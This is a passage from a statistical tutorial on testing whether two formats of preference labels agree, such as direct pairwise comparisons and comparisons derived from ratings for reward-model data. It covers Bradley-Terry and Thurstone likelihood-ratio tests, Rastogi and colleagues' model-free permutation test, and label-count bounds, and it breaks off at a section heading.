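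| Fitted probability, A over C | 0.769 | 0.842 | 0.691 |
| Maximised log-likelihood | −368.051 | −166.144 | −196.513 |

The statistic is therefore

$$\Lambda=2\,(-166.144-196.513+368.051)=10.79.$$

On 2 degrees of freedom the p-value is $e^{-\Lambda/2}$, or 0.0045. The test rejects equality at the 1 percent level.

We can also compare the proportions for each pair directly, without the model. Pearson's chi-square statistic for a pair is the squared difference between its two proportions, divided by the estimated variance of that difference. It is 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and 6.26 for A over C. The sum is 10.65 on 3 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.014. The likelihood-ratio version gives 10.75 and a p-value of 0.013. Neither version rejects equality at the 1 percent level.

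Whether we find a difference at the 1 percent level depends on whether we assume Bradley-Terry, because the two statistics are nearly equal but their thresholds are not. Comparing three unrestricted proportions gives three degrees of freedom and a threshold of 11.34. Comparing three scores gives only two, because their zero is arbitrary, and the threshold is 9.21. Bradley-Terry can express nearly all of the difference between the formats in this example, so dropping the model raises the threshold but barely increases the statistic.

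If Bradley-Terry holds in both formats, both p-values are valid and the test on 2 degrees of freedom is more sensitive here. The counts look compatible with Bradley-Terry. Comparing each format's fit with its raw proportions gives goodness-of-fit statistics of 0.008 and 0.001, each on 1 degree of freedom. But a test with 300 labels per format could easily miss a moderate violation. The analyst should choose between the two tests of format difference before seeing the labels, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value would push the Type I error rate above the stated level. For these data, both tests reject at the 5 percent level, so the conclusion is the same with either.

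### Shared scores with a different noise scale

In the example, the score gaps from the ratings are 0.48 times as large as those from the direct comparisons. We would expect this if both formats reflected the same opinions but the ratings were noisier.

Shah and colleagues write the general score-based model as $F((w_i-w_j)/\sigma)$, where a larger $\sigma$ means noisier comparisons. They assume that $\sigma$ is known, since widely spaced items judged noisily can't be told apart from closely spaced items judged precisely in a single dataset. Two datasets that share their scores are enough to estimate the ratio of their noise levels. This makes it possible to fit a model between the pooled fit and the separate fits, under the hypothesis of equal scores up to scale. Both formats share one set of scores, but a factor $c$ multiplies every score difference in the ratings-derived comparisons. If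 $c$ is 0.5, ratings-derived comparisons have twice the noise level of direct ones.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores, same noise | $d-1$ | −368.051 |
| Same scores, different noise | $d$ | −362.657 |
| Separate scores | $2(d-1)$ | −362.657 |

The extra model splits $\Lambda$ into two parts. The first is twice the gain in log-likelihood from the top row to the middle row, and it tests whether the noise is equal, on 1 degree of freedom. The second is twice the gain from the middle row to the bottom row, and it tests whether the formats disagree about the items in any other way, on the remaining $d-2$ degrees of freedom. In the example, the first statistic is 10.79 (p = 0.001) and the second is zero to two decimal places, so a difference in scale explains the entire rejection.

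This example divides more cleanly than a real dataset would, because the counts for A over B and B over C are equal within each format, which places B exactly halfway between A and C both times. A statistic of zero is also weak evidence that the scores are proportional. The ratings-derived labels place B halfway between C and A, but the 95 percent margin is about 35 percent of the distance between them, so B could be quite close to either. The estimate of $c$ is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.75. That interval includes 0.71, the value in the earlier example where each rating had as much noise as a whole direct comparison.

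Ordinary logistic regression can't estimate $c$ directly, because $c$ multiplies the unknown scores. One can instead pick a value of $c$, multiply the predictors in every ratings-derived row by it, and fit one regression to all the labels. Repeating this over a grid of values and keeping the best fit gives both $c$ and the maximised log-likelihood. The method needs items that differ clearly in quality. If all the scores were equal, every value of $c$ would fit equally well, and the chi-square thresholds for both parts of the test would be wrong.

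Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have used this idea for decades. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach*, describe a method for analysing different kinds of data together while letting the amount of unexplained variation differ between them. They use it to test for rank-order and fatigue effects in surveys of hypothetical choices.

Noise is only one interpretation of $c$. If people saw smaller differences between responses when rating them one at a time, the scores would move closer together, and the probabilities would be the same as if the noise had grown. Davis, Burton and Kragt pass on a related warning that even if a model lets both preferences and scale vary between people, it may not be possible to separate the two from the data. With two formats and one shared set of scores, we can estimate $c$ but not identify its cause. Having the same people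 repeat both tasks could help, since extra noise should make them contradict themselves more often.

### Repeating the test with Thurstone

The test under Thurstone uses $\Phi$ instead of the logistic function, which in regression software means choosing the probit link. Win totals no longer contain all the information, so a computer has to maximise the likelihood, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

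| | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap, direct comparisons | 0.837 | 0.508 |
| Score gap, ratings-derived comparisons | 0.402 | 0.250 |
| Noise ratio $c$ | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Fitted probability, A over B (direct) | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| Fitted probability, A over C (direct) | 0.842 | 0.845 |
| $\Lambda$ on 2 degrees of freedom | 10.79 | 10.79 |
| p-value | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

Apart from the units of the scores, almost nothing changes. The test statistics differ by about 0.003.

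This closeness is typical. In *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009) found that the two curves are closest with a scaling factor of 1.702, which keeps $\sigma(1.702z)$ within 0.0095 of $\Phi(z)$ for every $z$. The largest gap is at $z=\pm0.57$, where the normal curve gives a probability of 0.716 and the logistic curve 0.725. Even if we already knew the scores, we would need more than 17,000 labels on a single pair to tell those two probabilities apart with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. Bradley reports that the models give very similar results in applications, and cites a comparison on test data about typewriter carbon papers.

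On very lopsided pairs, upsets (wins by the weaker item) are less likely under Thurstone than under Bradley-Terry. Each upset therefore worsens a Thurstone fit more, and a few careless clicks on obvious pairs could affect it noticeably. Running the test with both models takes little extra work. If the results differ, the upsets on lopsided pairs are the first labels to check. Matching results are not evidence that either model is right, since both assume a single score per item and that assumption may be wrong.

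### What the test needs from the data

The comparisons within each format must link all the items. If nobody compared any item in one group with any item in another, the data can't show how far apart the groups are. The formats don't have to cover the same pairs. Direct comparisons of A with B and B with C, together with ratings-derived comparisons of A with C and B with C, would be enough to compute $\Lambda$. But the test would then rely on the model's predictions for the pairs that each format lacks, and no one could check those predictions against the labels.

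Reward-model data break this condition because people compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms its own disconnected group. We can still fit the model within each prompt and add up the statistics, and the degrees of freedom become the number of responses minus the number of prompts. For 500 prompts with four responses each, that is 1,500, compared with 3,000 for an unrestricted comparison of every pair. With two responses per prompt, both figures are 500, because Bradley-Terry can fit any single probability exactly. Assuming the model has no benefit in that case unless we add a further restriction, such as a shared noise ratio.

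The fits also fail if one item wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the likelihood and the best estimate is infinite. The same problem arises if a group of items always beats the rest. The condition for a unique finite fit is that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group wins at least once against the other. Ford proved this in 1957, as cited in *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023). Regression software may not make the failure obvious, and can return a large score with an enormous standard error.

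We can still compute $\Lambda$ when a score is infinite, because the log-likelihood approaches a finite limit. Bradley gives an example from a taste test of four products, in which two always beat the other two. The labels determine the relative scores within the winning pair and within the losing pair, but the distance between the pairs is infinite. The chi-square approximation is doubtful in such cases because it assumes that the best estimates lie inside the range of possible scores. Cattelan mentions methods that keep the scores finite by penalising the likelihood or reducing bias.

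Finally, there must be enough labels for the chi-square approximation to be accurate. Bradley compared the approximation with exact significance levels in small experiments, for the simpler test of whether all items are equally good, and judged it usable with modest numbers of labels per pair. Yan and colleagues simulated 30 items with three comparisons per pair, modelled on a basketball season, and tested whether small groups of items had equal scores. At a nominal 5 percent level, the likelihood-ratio test wrongly rejected between 5.2 and 5.4 percent of the time. Although each pair had only three labels, each item took part in 87 comparisons, and the model estimates scores for items rather than pairs.

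In the same paper, Yan and colleagues warn that the statistic does not approach a chi-square distribution under Bradley-Terry when the null hypothesis fixes the scores of a few items at specified values, the total number of items grows, and the labels per pair stay few. They do not study tests of one format against another, so neither the good simulation results nor this failure necessarily applies to such tests.

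With few labels per item, finding the threshold by simulation is safer. The analyst generates artificial labels for both formats from the pooled fit, keeping the real number of labels on each pair, and computes $\Lambda$ for the artificial data. After several thousand repetitions, the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one is an approximate p-value. This p-value doesn't rely on the chi-square distribution, but it still assumes that the model is correct and that the labels are independent.

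Some analysts instead use a Wald test, which compares the estimated differences in scores with their standard errors. In the simulations with 30 items, Yan and colleagues found it somewhat less powerful than the likelihood-ratio test. In one setting with four items under test, the Wald test detected a real difference 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the likelihood-ratio test. Part of that gap arises because the Wald test was stricter in practice, wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis 4.4 percent of the time in the same setting, compared with 5.4 percent for the likelihood-ratio test.

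## Testing for a difference without a model

The Pearson statistic in the last example required no model, but it required many labels on every pair, because its chi-square threshold is unreliable when a pair has only two or three. Rastogi and colleagues designed a test for data with many pairs and few labels on each. It puts no restriction on $P$ or $Q$, so it remains valid if preferences are cyclic or some pairs are much easier to compare than others.

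### The statistic

Suppose item $i$ beats item $j$ in $X$ of $k$ direct comparisons and in $Y$ of $k$ ratings-derived ones, with true probabilities $p$ and $q$. The squared difference between $X/k$ and $Y/k$ is a biased measure of disagreement because it is positive on average even if the formats agree ($p = q$). With four labels from each format on an evenly matched pair, chance alone produces a root-mean-square difference of 0.35 between the two proportions.

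Multiplying two separate differences avoids the problem. We take two direct labels, $a_1,a_2$, and two labels derived from ratings, $b_1,b_2$, each equal to 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost. Both $a_1-b_1$ and $a_2-b_2$ have expectation $p-q$, and they are independent, so their product has expectation $(p-q)^2$ with no contribution from noise.

The same idea works for comparing two groups of networks, where the presence or absence of a link between two nodes takes the place of a label on a pair of items. Ghoshdastidar, Gutzeit and colleagues (2017), in *Two-sample Hypothesis Testing for Inhomogeneous Random Graphs*, split each group's networks into two halves and multiply the difference found in one half by the difference found in the other. Rastogi and colleagues' statistic is equivalent to averaging the product over every way of choosing and matching the labels, which wastes less information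 than a single split. After multiplying by $k/2$, the term for one pair is

$$t_{ij}=\frac{X(X-1)+Y(Y-1)}{2(k-1)}-\frac{XY}{k}.$$

To check the expectation, note that $X(X-1)$ counts the ordered pairs of direct labels that $i$ won. There are $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of labels, and $i$ wins both with probability $p^2$, so $X(X-1)$ has expectation $k(k-1)p^2$. In the same way $Y(Y-1)$ has expectation $k(k-1)q^2$, and $XY$ has expectation $k^2pq$ because the formats are independent. Therefore

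$$\mathbb{E}[t_{ij}]=\frac{kp^2}{2}+\frac{kq^2}{2}-kpq=\frac{k(p-q)^2}{2}.$$

The test statistic $T$ is the sum of $t_{ij}$ over all pairs. It has expectation zero if $P=Q$ and a positive expectation otherwise.

Here are three results with $k=4$:

| Direct wins, ratings-derived wins | Calculation | $t_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | $(6+0)/6-3/4$ | 0.25 |
| 4, 0 | $(12+0)/6-0$ | 2 |
| 2, 2 | $(2+2)/6-4/4$ | −1/3 |

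A squared difference can't be negative, so the last value looks odd. Rearranging the formula explains it:

$$t_{ij}=\frac{(X-Y)^2}{2k}-\frac{X(k-X)+Y(k-Y)}{2k(k-1)}.$$

The first part is the squared difference in wins, and the second is an estimate of how much of it chance would produce. When both formats split 2–2, the observed difference is zero, but labels this mixed would usually differ by chance, so the term is negative and counts as evidence of agreement. These negative terms cancel the positive ones that chance produces on other pairs. If we replaced them with zero, each evenly matched pair would add 0.14 to $T$ on average even when the formats agree. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, and if all were evenly matched, this would add 27 to $T$, about five times its standard deviation.

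The number of labels may also vary. With $k_P$ direct labels on a pair and $k_Q$ ratings-derived ones, the term becomes

$$t_{ij}=\frac{k_Pk_Q}{k_P+k_Q}\left[\frac{X(X-1)}{k_P(k_P-1)}+\frac{Y(Y-1)}{k_Q(k_Q-1)}-\frac{2XY}{k_Pk_Q}\right],$$

and its expectation is $(p-q)^2$ times the fraction in front. The test leaves out any pair with fewer than two labels from either format.

We can also use $T$ to estimate how far apart the formats are. With $k$ labels per format on each of $N$ pairs, $2T/(kN)$ is an unbiased estimate of the average squared difference. In the earlier example with 100 labels per pair, $T$ is 1.49 and the estimated root-mean-square difference is 0.10. The raw proportions differ by 0.12, so part of that difference is probably noise.

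### Why the published threshold is too high

In its simplest form, the test rejects $P=Q$ if $T\ge 11d$. Rastogi and colleagues chose this threshold to prove that, if the matrices are far enough apart, the probabilities of a Type I and a Type II error add up to at most one third. The proof bounds the variance of $T$ under the null hypothesis by $24d^2$. It then uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which any variable with variance $s^2$ exceeds its mean by $u$ or more with probability at most $s^2/(s^2+u^2)$. With $s^2=24d^2$ and $u=11d$, the probability of a Type I error is at most $24/145$, just under one sixth.

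Take 20 items, so that the threshold is 220. If $P=Q$, the exact variance of a single term is

$$\operatorname{Var}(t_{ij})=\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\frac{2k-1}{k-1}.$$

With $k=4$, the variance for a single pair is largest when the pair is evenly matched, at 0.146. The total variance over the 190 pairs is therefore at most 28, far below the bound of 9,600 used in the proof. The standard deviation of $T$ is about 5.3, which puts the threshold about 42 standard deviations above zero.

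The expected value of $T$ reaches 220 only if the formats differ by 0.76 on every pair. A threshold of about 9 would give a Type I error of roughly 5 percent for evenly matched pairs, and the expected value of $T$ reaches it when the formats differ by 0.15. With two labels per pair, $T$ cannot reach the published threshold, because each term is at most 1 and their sum is at most 190. Using the same inequality to lower the Type I error to 5 percent raises the threshold to $21.4d$, or 427, which is above 380, the largest possible value of $T$ with four labels per pair.

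Nearly all of the excess comes from the bound on the variance. Chebyshev's inequality with the true variance would give a threshold of 12 for a one-sixth error.

Thresholds from proofs of this kind can also be too low. Dan (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing for Inhomogeneous Random Graphs in Non-Integral $L_r$ Norms*, derives thresholds for related tests on networks, which are also designed to limit the sum of the two errors. In one set of simulations, the resulting test rejected a true null hypothesis 43 percent of the time. An analyst who wants a 5 percent test should find the threshold from the data.

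### The permutation test

If the formats agree, it makes no difference which of a pair's labels we call direct and which ratings-derived. The permutation test therefore compares the observed $T$ with the values it takes when we hand out the format names at random. Rastogi and colleagues describe the procedure and use it for all their experiments on pairwise comparisons:

1. Compute $T$ from the real data.
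2. For each pair of items, put the labels from both formats together. Pick $k_P$ of them at random, call those direct, and call the rest ratings-derived. Do this separately for every pair.
3. Recompute $T$ from the reshuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of $R$ times, and count the number $b$ of reshuffled values that are at least as large as the real one.
5. Report the p-value $(b+1)/(R+1)$, and reject $P=Q$ if it is no greater than the chosen level.

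Labels can be swapped only with other labels for the same pair. Under the null hypothesis, $p_{ij}=q_{ij}$ for each pair, but different pairs can have very different probabilities, so a label for A against B can't be swapped with one for B against C.

We can carry out the procedure exactly for the three results in the first table, which have $T=0.25+2-1/3=1.92$. In each pair, $i$ won four of the eight labels, and there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight to call direct.

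| Reshuffled result | Number of ways | $t_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 or 0–4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3–1 or 1–3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2–2 | 36 | −1/3 |

The average of $t_{ij}$ over the 70 ways is exactly zero. A reshuffle reaches 1.92 only if at least one pair comes out 4–0 or 0–4 and the other two are not both 2–2. This happens in 6.1 percent of all possible reshuffles, so the p-value is 0.061.

About two thirds of that 6.1 percent comes from reshuffles in which $T$ equals its observed value. Counting only larger values would lower the p-value to 0.020 and make the result significant at the 5 percent level. A program can mistakenly exclude ties because adding 2, 0.25 and −1/3 in a different order may change the last decimal place of $T$. Rounding $T$ before the comparison prevents this error.

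When every pair has $k$ labels from each format, the calculation simplifies further. Reshuffling doesn't change a pair's total number of wins, and for a fixed total, $t_{ij}$ is a constant plus a fixed multiple of $(X-Y)^2$. Summing the squared differences in wins therefore gives the same p-value as computing $T$. We still need the full formula if the number of labels varies between pairs, or if we want to estimate the size of the difference.

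For the three responses with 100 labels per pair, the permutation p-value is about 0.02. Pearson's test gave 0.014 and the likelihood-ratio test under Bradley-Terry gave 0.0045. Unlike Pearson's statistic, $T$ doesn't divide each squared difference by its variance, so it gives less weight to lopsided pairs, and the largest difference in this example is on the most lopsided pair.

### The plus-one correction

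Rastogi and colleagues' written procedure reports $b/R$. Most statisticians would now add one to both numbers, for the reason given in Phipson and Smyth's *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010). Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement of the labels is as likely as any other. The real value of $T$ and the $R$ reshuffled values make $R+1$ values in total, and, leaving ties aside, the real value is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The chance that at most $b$ of the reshuffled values are as large as the real one is therefore $(b+1)/(R+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an equivalent method, which includes the original data among the reshuffles and then uses the simple proportion.

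Without the correction, the test rejects too often. Phipson and Smyth show that for a statistic without ties, a nominal 5 percent test has a true Type I error of 9.5 percent with 20 reshuffles. The same formula gives 5.9 percent with 100 reshuffles and 5.1 percent with 1,000. The difference hardly matters for a single test with thousands of reshuffles. It matters more when testing many groups of prompts separately, because the uncorrected p-value $b/R$ can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any adjustment for multiple tests. In their example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 reshuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

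The number of reshuffles also limits the precision of the p-value. Near 0.05, the standard error is about 0.007 with 999 reshuffles and 0.002 with 9,999, so it is worth using more reshuffles when the result is borderline.

### When labels are not independent

Reshuffling the labels one by one assumes that they are independent. If each annotator labelled many pairs, the safe procedure is to keep each annotator's labels together when reshuffling, which leaves far fewer possible arrangements. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues had the same problem when they reshuffled whole networks between groups. Their results were reasonable with ten or more networks per group, but not with two.

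Rastogi and colleagues extend the test to rankings by computing $T$ from the pairwise comparisons in each ranking. Because comparisons from one ranking depend on each other, the permutation step moves whole rankings between the groups. This controls the Type I error even if the analyst uses every pair in each ranking, provided that the sets of items people ranked come from the same distribution in both groups. The test found differences in sushi preferences between men and women, between older and younger people, and between regions of Japan, both when everyone ranked the same ten types and when each person ranked ten out of a hundred. The test can miss differences between groups that have the same pairwise probabilities. If half of one group ranks three items A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise probability is 0.5. The same is true of a group that ranks the items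 at random, so $T$ can't distinguish the two groups.

### Why each pair needs two labels from each format

The formula for $t_{ij}$ divides by $k-1$, so it is undefined when $k=1$. The permutation test also fails, because with one label from each format, reshuffling can only swap the two labels. This leaves $(X-Y)^2$ unchanged, so the p-value is always 1.

No other model-free test does better. Suppose we have three items and one label from each format on each of the three pairs, and consider two cases. In the first, people choose at random in both formats, so every entry of $P$ and $Q$ is 0.5. In the second, direct comparisons are still random, but the ratings always favour one particular item in each pair. We don't know which one, so $Q$ has eight possible versions, which we treat as equally likely.

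| | Equal matrices | Unequal matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Probability $p$ for each pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability $q$ for each pair | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Chance of any particular set of three ratings-derived labels | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Chance that two ratings-derived labels on one pair would agree | 1/2 | 1 |

In the third row, each possible dataset has the same probability in both cases, even though the unequal $p$ and $q$ differ by 0.5 on every pair. A test that wrongly rejects equal matrices 5 percent of the time therefore also rejects the unequal ones 5 percent of the time, averaged over the eight versions. It can reject some versions more often only by rejecting others less often.

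A second label on each pair removes the difficulty. The two labels will always agree if ratings always favour the same item, but only half the time if ratings are random. Random labels would agree on all of ten pairs with probability 1/1,024. Adding more pairs with a single label each doesn't help, because the difficulty remains for any number of pairs.

Rastogi and colleagues prove the general result with this construction. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues found the same barrier for networks. They give the example that you need a second network from the same source to tell whether the links are random or fixed, because fixed links would make the two networks identical.

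The result applies only when no model is assumed. Under Bradley-Terry, which links the pairs, one label on each pair can be enough. The result also covers only root-mean-square differences up to 0.5. *Two-Sample Testing on Pairwise Comparison Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, a shorter conference paper by the same group (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues), states it for differences of any size, which is too strong. If the formats agree, two labels on the same pair differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a label favours the first item, and this is never more than one half. Single labels that conflicted on 80 percent of a thousand pairs would therefore show that the formats differ, though disagreement on that scale is unlikely with real preference labels.

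The requirement can remove most of a dataset. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the relative strength of football teams in four European leagues changed between two seasons, and found no significant difference (p = 0.971). Each pair of teams meets twice a season, and the analysis dropped draws. About a quarter of the matches between these teams were draws, so if draws fall at random, only around 170 of the 528 pairs had two decisive matches in each season. By the calculation in the next part, a test on 170 pairs with two labels each would reliably detect only root-mean-square changes of about 0.3 or more in the win probabilities, and real changes could easily be smaller.

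### Many prompts with a few responses each

We can compute $T$ even though reward-model data has no links between prompts, because $T$ treats each pair separately. We compute a term for every pair of responses that share a prompt, then add up all $N$ terms. For example, a thousand prompts with two responses each give $N = 1{,}000$ pairs.

Let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square difference between the formats, so that $\delta^2$ is the average of $(p-q)^2$ over the pairs. With $k$ labels per pair from each format, the expected value of $T$ is

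$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{Nk\delta^2}{2}.$$

For near-even pairs, where $p(1-p)$ is close to 1/4, the standard deviation of $T$ when the formats agree is

$$s=\frac14\sqrt{N\,\frac{2k-1}{k-1}}.$$

For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the threshold is about $1.645\,s$. To exceed it 90 percent of the time, the expected value of $T$ must be higher by another 1.28 standard deviations. Using $s$ for both steps and solving for $\delta$ gives

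$$\delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{2.93}{2k\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{2k-1}{k-1}}}.$$

The last square root only falls from 1.73 for $k=2$ to 1.41 for large $k$, so the detectable difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k\sqrt N}$. The dependence on $N$ is weak because the expected value of $T$ is proportional to $N\delta^2$ and its noise to $\sqrt N$, so the smallest detectable $\delta^2$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and $\delta$ only as $1/N^{1/4}$. Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as many labels per pair or sixteen times as many pairs. For $d$ items compared in all pairs, $\sqrt N$ is about $0.7d$, which gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{kd}$. Rastogi and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate without a model, up to a constant factor.

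With $N=1{,}000$ and $k=3$, $s$ is 12.5 and the threshold is 20.6, so the formula gives $\delta=0.156$. $T$ varies slightly more when the formats differ, and adjusting for this raises $\delta$ to 0.159. The test can therefore reliably detect a root-mean-square difference of about 0.16. The values in the table also include this adjustment.

| Pairs | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
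| 100 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Labels are less noisy for pairs in which one item is strongly preferred. If the preference probabilities are around 0.8 instead of 0.5, the figure for 1,000 pairs and three labels falls from 0.16 to 0.13.

These differences are large compared with what we might expect. In the earlier example with items A, B and C, where the formats differed only in noise and rounding, the two matrices differed by about 0.09 with ties split by a coin toss. If 1,000 pairs resembled those three, a test with three labels per pair from each format would detect the difference about 40 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent would take roughly 4,600 pairs, or 14,000 labels from each format.

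Few reward-model datasets have repeated labels on the same pair, so a developer will usually have to collect them for the test. For a fixed number of labels, the test is more sensitive with more labels on fewer pairs, although a smaller set of pairs may represent the full dataset less well. With 6,000 labels from each format, the test can detect a difference of 0.15 if 3,000 pairs get two labels each, and 0.11 if 1,000 pairs get six each. For ratings, each label on a pair should come from a different person who rated both responses, so six labels take six raters and twelve ratings.

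### Large differences on a few pairs

Because $T$ adds up squared differences over all pairs, it is best at detecting small differences on many of them. It can miss a large difference on a few pairs because of the noise from the rest. Dan's simulations compared groups of networks with 8,128 possible links, with 172 observations of every link in each group. When the groups differed on only two links, by 0.43 on each, a squared-difference statistic similar to $T$ detected the difference 17 percent of the time. A statistic based on third powers, which gives large differences more weight, detected it 58 percent of the time. The squared statistic did better when the difference was spread over 64 links or more.

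With that many labels per pair, an analyst can also test each pair separately. A difference of 0.43 with 172 labels in each format is about ten standard errors, and a pair needs about 4.5 to be significant after a correction for 8,128 tests. Three labels per pair are too few for this. In an evenly matched pair, one format will favour an item 3–0 and the other 0–3 by chance one time in 32, so about 31 of 1,000 such pairs would show the largest possible disagreement even if the formats were identical. With so few labels, the overall test can establish that the formats differ somewhere, but to find out where, the analyst has to add up the terms within groups of prompts, such as coding questions or requests for advice, and test each group separately.

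## How many labels a correct model saves, and what it costs to check the model

A test that assumes a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model should need fewer labels than a model-free test, because these models link the preference probabilities of different pairs. To find out how many fewer, Rastogi and colleagues ask how small a difference any test could detect under each assumption.

### The critical radius

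Their measure of the distance between the formats is

$$\varepsilon=\frac1d\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})^2},$$

which is almost the same as the root-mean-square difference per pair once there are more than a few items. For a given test and a given $\varepsilon$, take the highest probability of a Type I error over all equal matrices, and add the highest probability of a Type II error over all matrices at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The critical radius is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some test keeps this sum to one third or less. (The choice of one third is arbitrary.) A modelling assumption rules out some matrices, so it can shrink the radius but never enlarge it.

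Rastogi and colleagues prove these bounds on the squared critical radius, up to constant factors:

| Assumption about $P$ and $Q$ | Their test achieves | No test can do better than |
|---|---|---|
| None, with $k\ge2$ | $1/(kd)$ | $1/(kd)$ |
| Weak or moderate transitivity | $1/(kd)$ | $1/(kd)$ |
| Strong transitivity | $1/(kd)$ | $1/(kd^{1.5})$ |
| Bradley-Terry, Thurstone or another score-based model | $1/(kd)$ | $1/(kd^{1.5})$ |

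The two bounds match in the first two rows, so knowing that people's preferences follow a consistent ordering reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. An analyst could use the test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* to support such an ordering, but a positive result would not justify collecting fewer labels.

To turn the rates into labels per pair, we can solve them for $k$. With every constant set to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, they give:

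| | $d=16$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(d\varepsilon^2)$ | 6.3 | 1 |
| $1/(d^{1.5}\varepsilon^2)$ | 1.6 | 0.1 |

These are not sample sizes, because the true constants are unknown and may differ between the two formulas. But according to the rates, the possible saving grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the model could save 2.5 times as many labels with 100 items as with 16.

### Two differences that are hard to detect

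Each lower bound comes from a difference between the formats that is as hard as possible to detect. In both cases, the two items in every direct comparison are equally likely to be preferred.

For moderate transitivity, Rastogi and colleagues split the items into a top half and a bottom half, and randomly match each top item with a different bottom item. In the ratings-derived labels, a top item beats its partner with probability $1/2+\eta$, and all other pairs are even. With 100 items and $\eta=0.3$, only 50 of the 4,950 pairs differ between the formats, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. The analyst does not know which 50 differ, and noise from the other 4,900 makes the difference hard to detect. Strong transitivity rules out these probabilities. A top item beats its partner 80 percent of the time, and the partner is even with the other bottom items, so the top item would have to beat those at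 least 80 percent of the time too.

The construction for score-based models raises the scores of a random half of the items and lowers the rest by the same amount. This gives every raised item an advantage over every lowered one, which changes 2,500 pairs. For the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.03, each of these probabilities moves by only 0.04, which is far too little to notice on any single pair. But a raised item gains against 50 opponents, so its extra wins add up. Any difference between two score-based matrices shows up in the items' total wins in this way, which is why the lower bound is smaller.

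### Whether a test can achieve the saving

There may be no test that reaches the lower bound of $1/(kd^{1.5})$. Rastogi and colleagues ran their model-free test on simulated data with 20 items and $\varepsilon^2=0.05$. The direct comparisons were coin tosses, and the ratings-derived ones followed the Bradley-Terry model, strong transitivity or no model. The test's power was the same in all three cases. They concluded that either a better test exists for the structured cases or the lower bound is too low, and their earlier conference paper lists closing the gap as an open problem.

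We should expect this test to have equal power, because the expected value of $T$ depends on the size of the differences between $P$ and $Q$ and not on their pattern. The simulation therefore shows that $T$ does not use the scores, but not whether another statistic could use them.

For Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, one can. Count each item's total wins in both formats, and add up the squared differences:

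$$W=\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}(X_{ij}-Y_{ij})\Big)^2.$$

If the formats agree, each item's difference is a sum of $d-1$ chance errors with a total variance of at most $k(d-1)/2$. Adding the squares over $d$ items gives a statistic $W$ that varies around its mean by order $kd^{1.5}$. If the formats differ, an item whose score has changed gains or loses wins against all its opponents. This raises $W$ by order $k^2d^3\varepsilon^2$, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. The increase is detectable once $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds some multiple of $1/(kd^{1.5})$, which is the lower bound, so these models do give the saving, at least up to a constant.

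The likelihood-ratio test should achieve the same rate. Yan and colleagues proved that the statistic for a test of $r$ scores in a large Bradley-Terry model varies around $r$ with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2r}$, as a chi-square variable would. Their theorem covers a single dataset. If it also holds for a comparison of two formats, the noise in $\Lambda$ is of order $\sqrt d$, which gives the same rate. A rough calculation for the simulation's Bradley-Terry case with two labels per pair suggests that $T$ would detect the difference about half the time and $\Lambda$ almost always.

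Neither argument works if we assume only strong transitivity. Two strongly transitive matrices can differ on every pair and still give each item the same expected number of wins.

### Strong transitivity with one label per pair

Testing for strong transitivity may be limited by computing time as well as by data. Rastogi and colleagues derive this from a problem about networks. A coin toss decides whether each pair among $d$ people are friends, and the problem is to detect whether someone then chose a group and made all its members friends. Checking every possible group can reveal quite a small one, but the number of groups quickly becomes too large to check as $d$ grows. Under the planted clique conjecture, no algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of $d$ can detect a group much smaller than $\sqrt d$.

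A strongly transitive matrix can hide a similar group. Suppose $m$ of the $d$ items always beat $m$ others, and all remaining pairs are even. The squared distance from a matrix of coin tosses is then $m^2/(2d^2)$, or $1/(2d)$ when $m=\sqrt d$. With one label per pair, a test has to find a small block of one-sided results in a table of random ones. Rastogi and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture is true, no fast test under strong transitivity can have a squared critical radius below order $1/(d(\log\log d)^2)$. The conference paper gives the bound as $1/d$. For 100 items the two bounds differ by a factor of about 2.3, which hardly matters because the constant is unknown.

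So with one label per pair, a fast test that assumes strong transitivity can barely improve on the rate $1/(kd)$. $T$ does not achieve that rate here, because it needs two labels per pair. The theorem does not cover two or more labels per pair, and it does not affect Bradley-Terry, where $W$ is quick to compute.

### Testing whether a model fits

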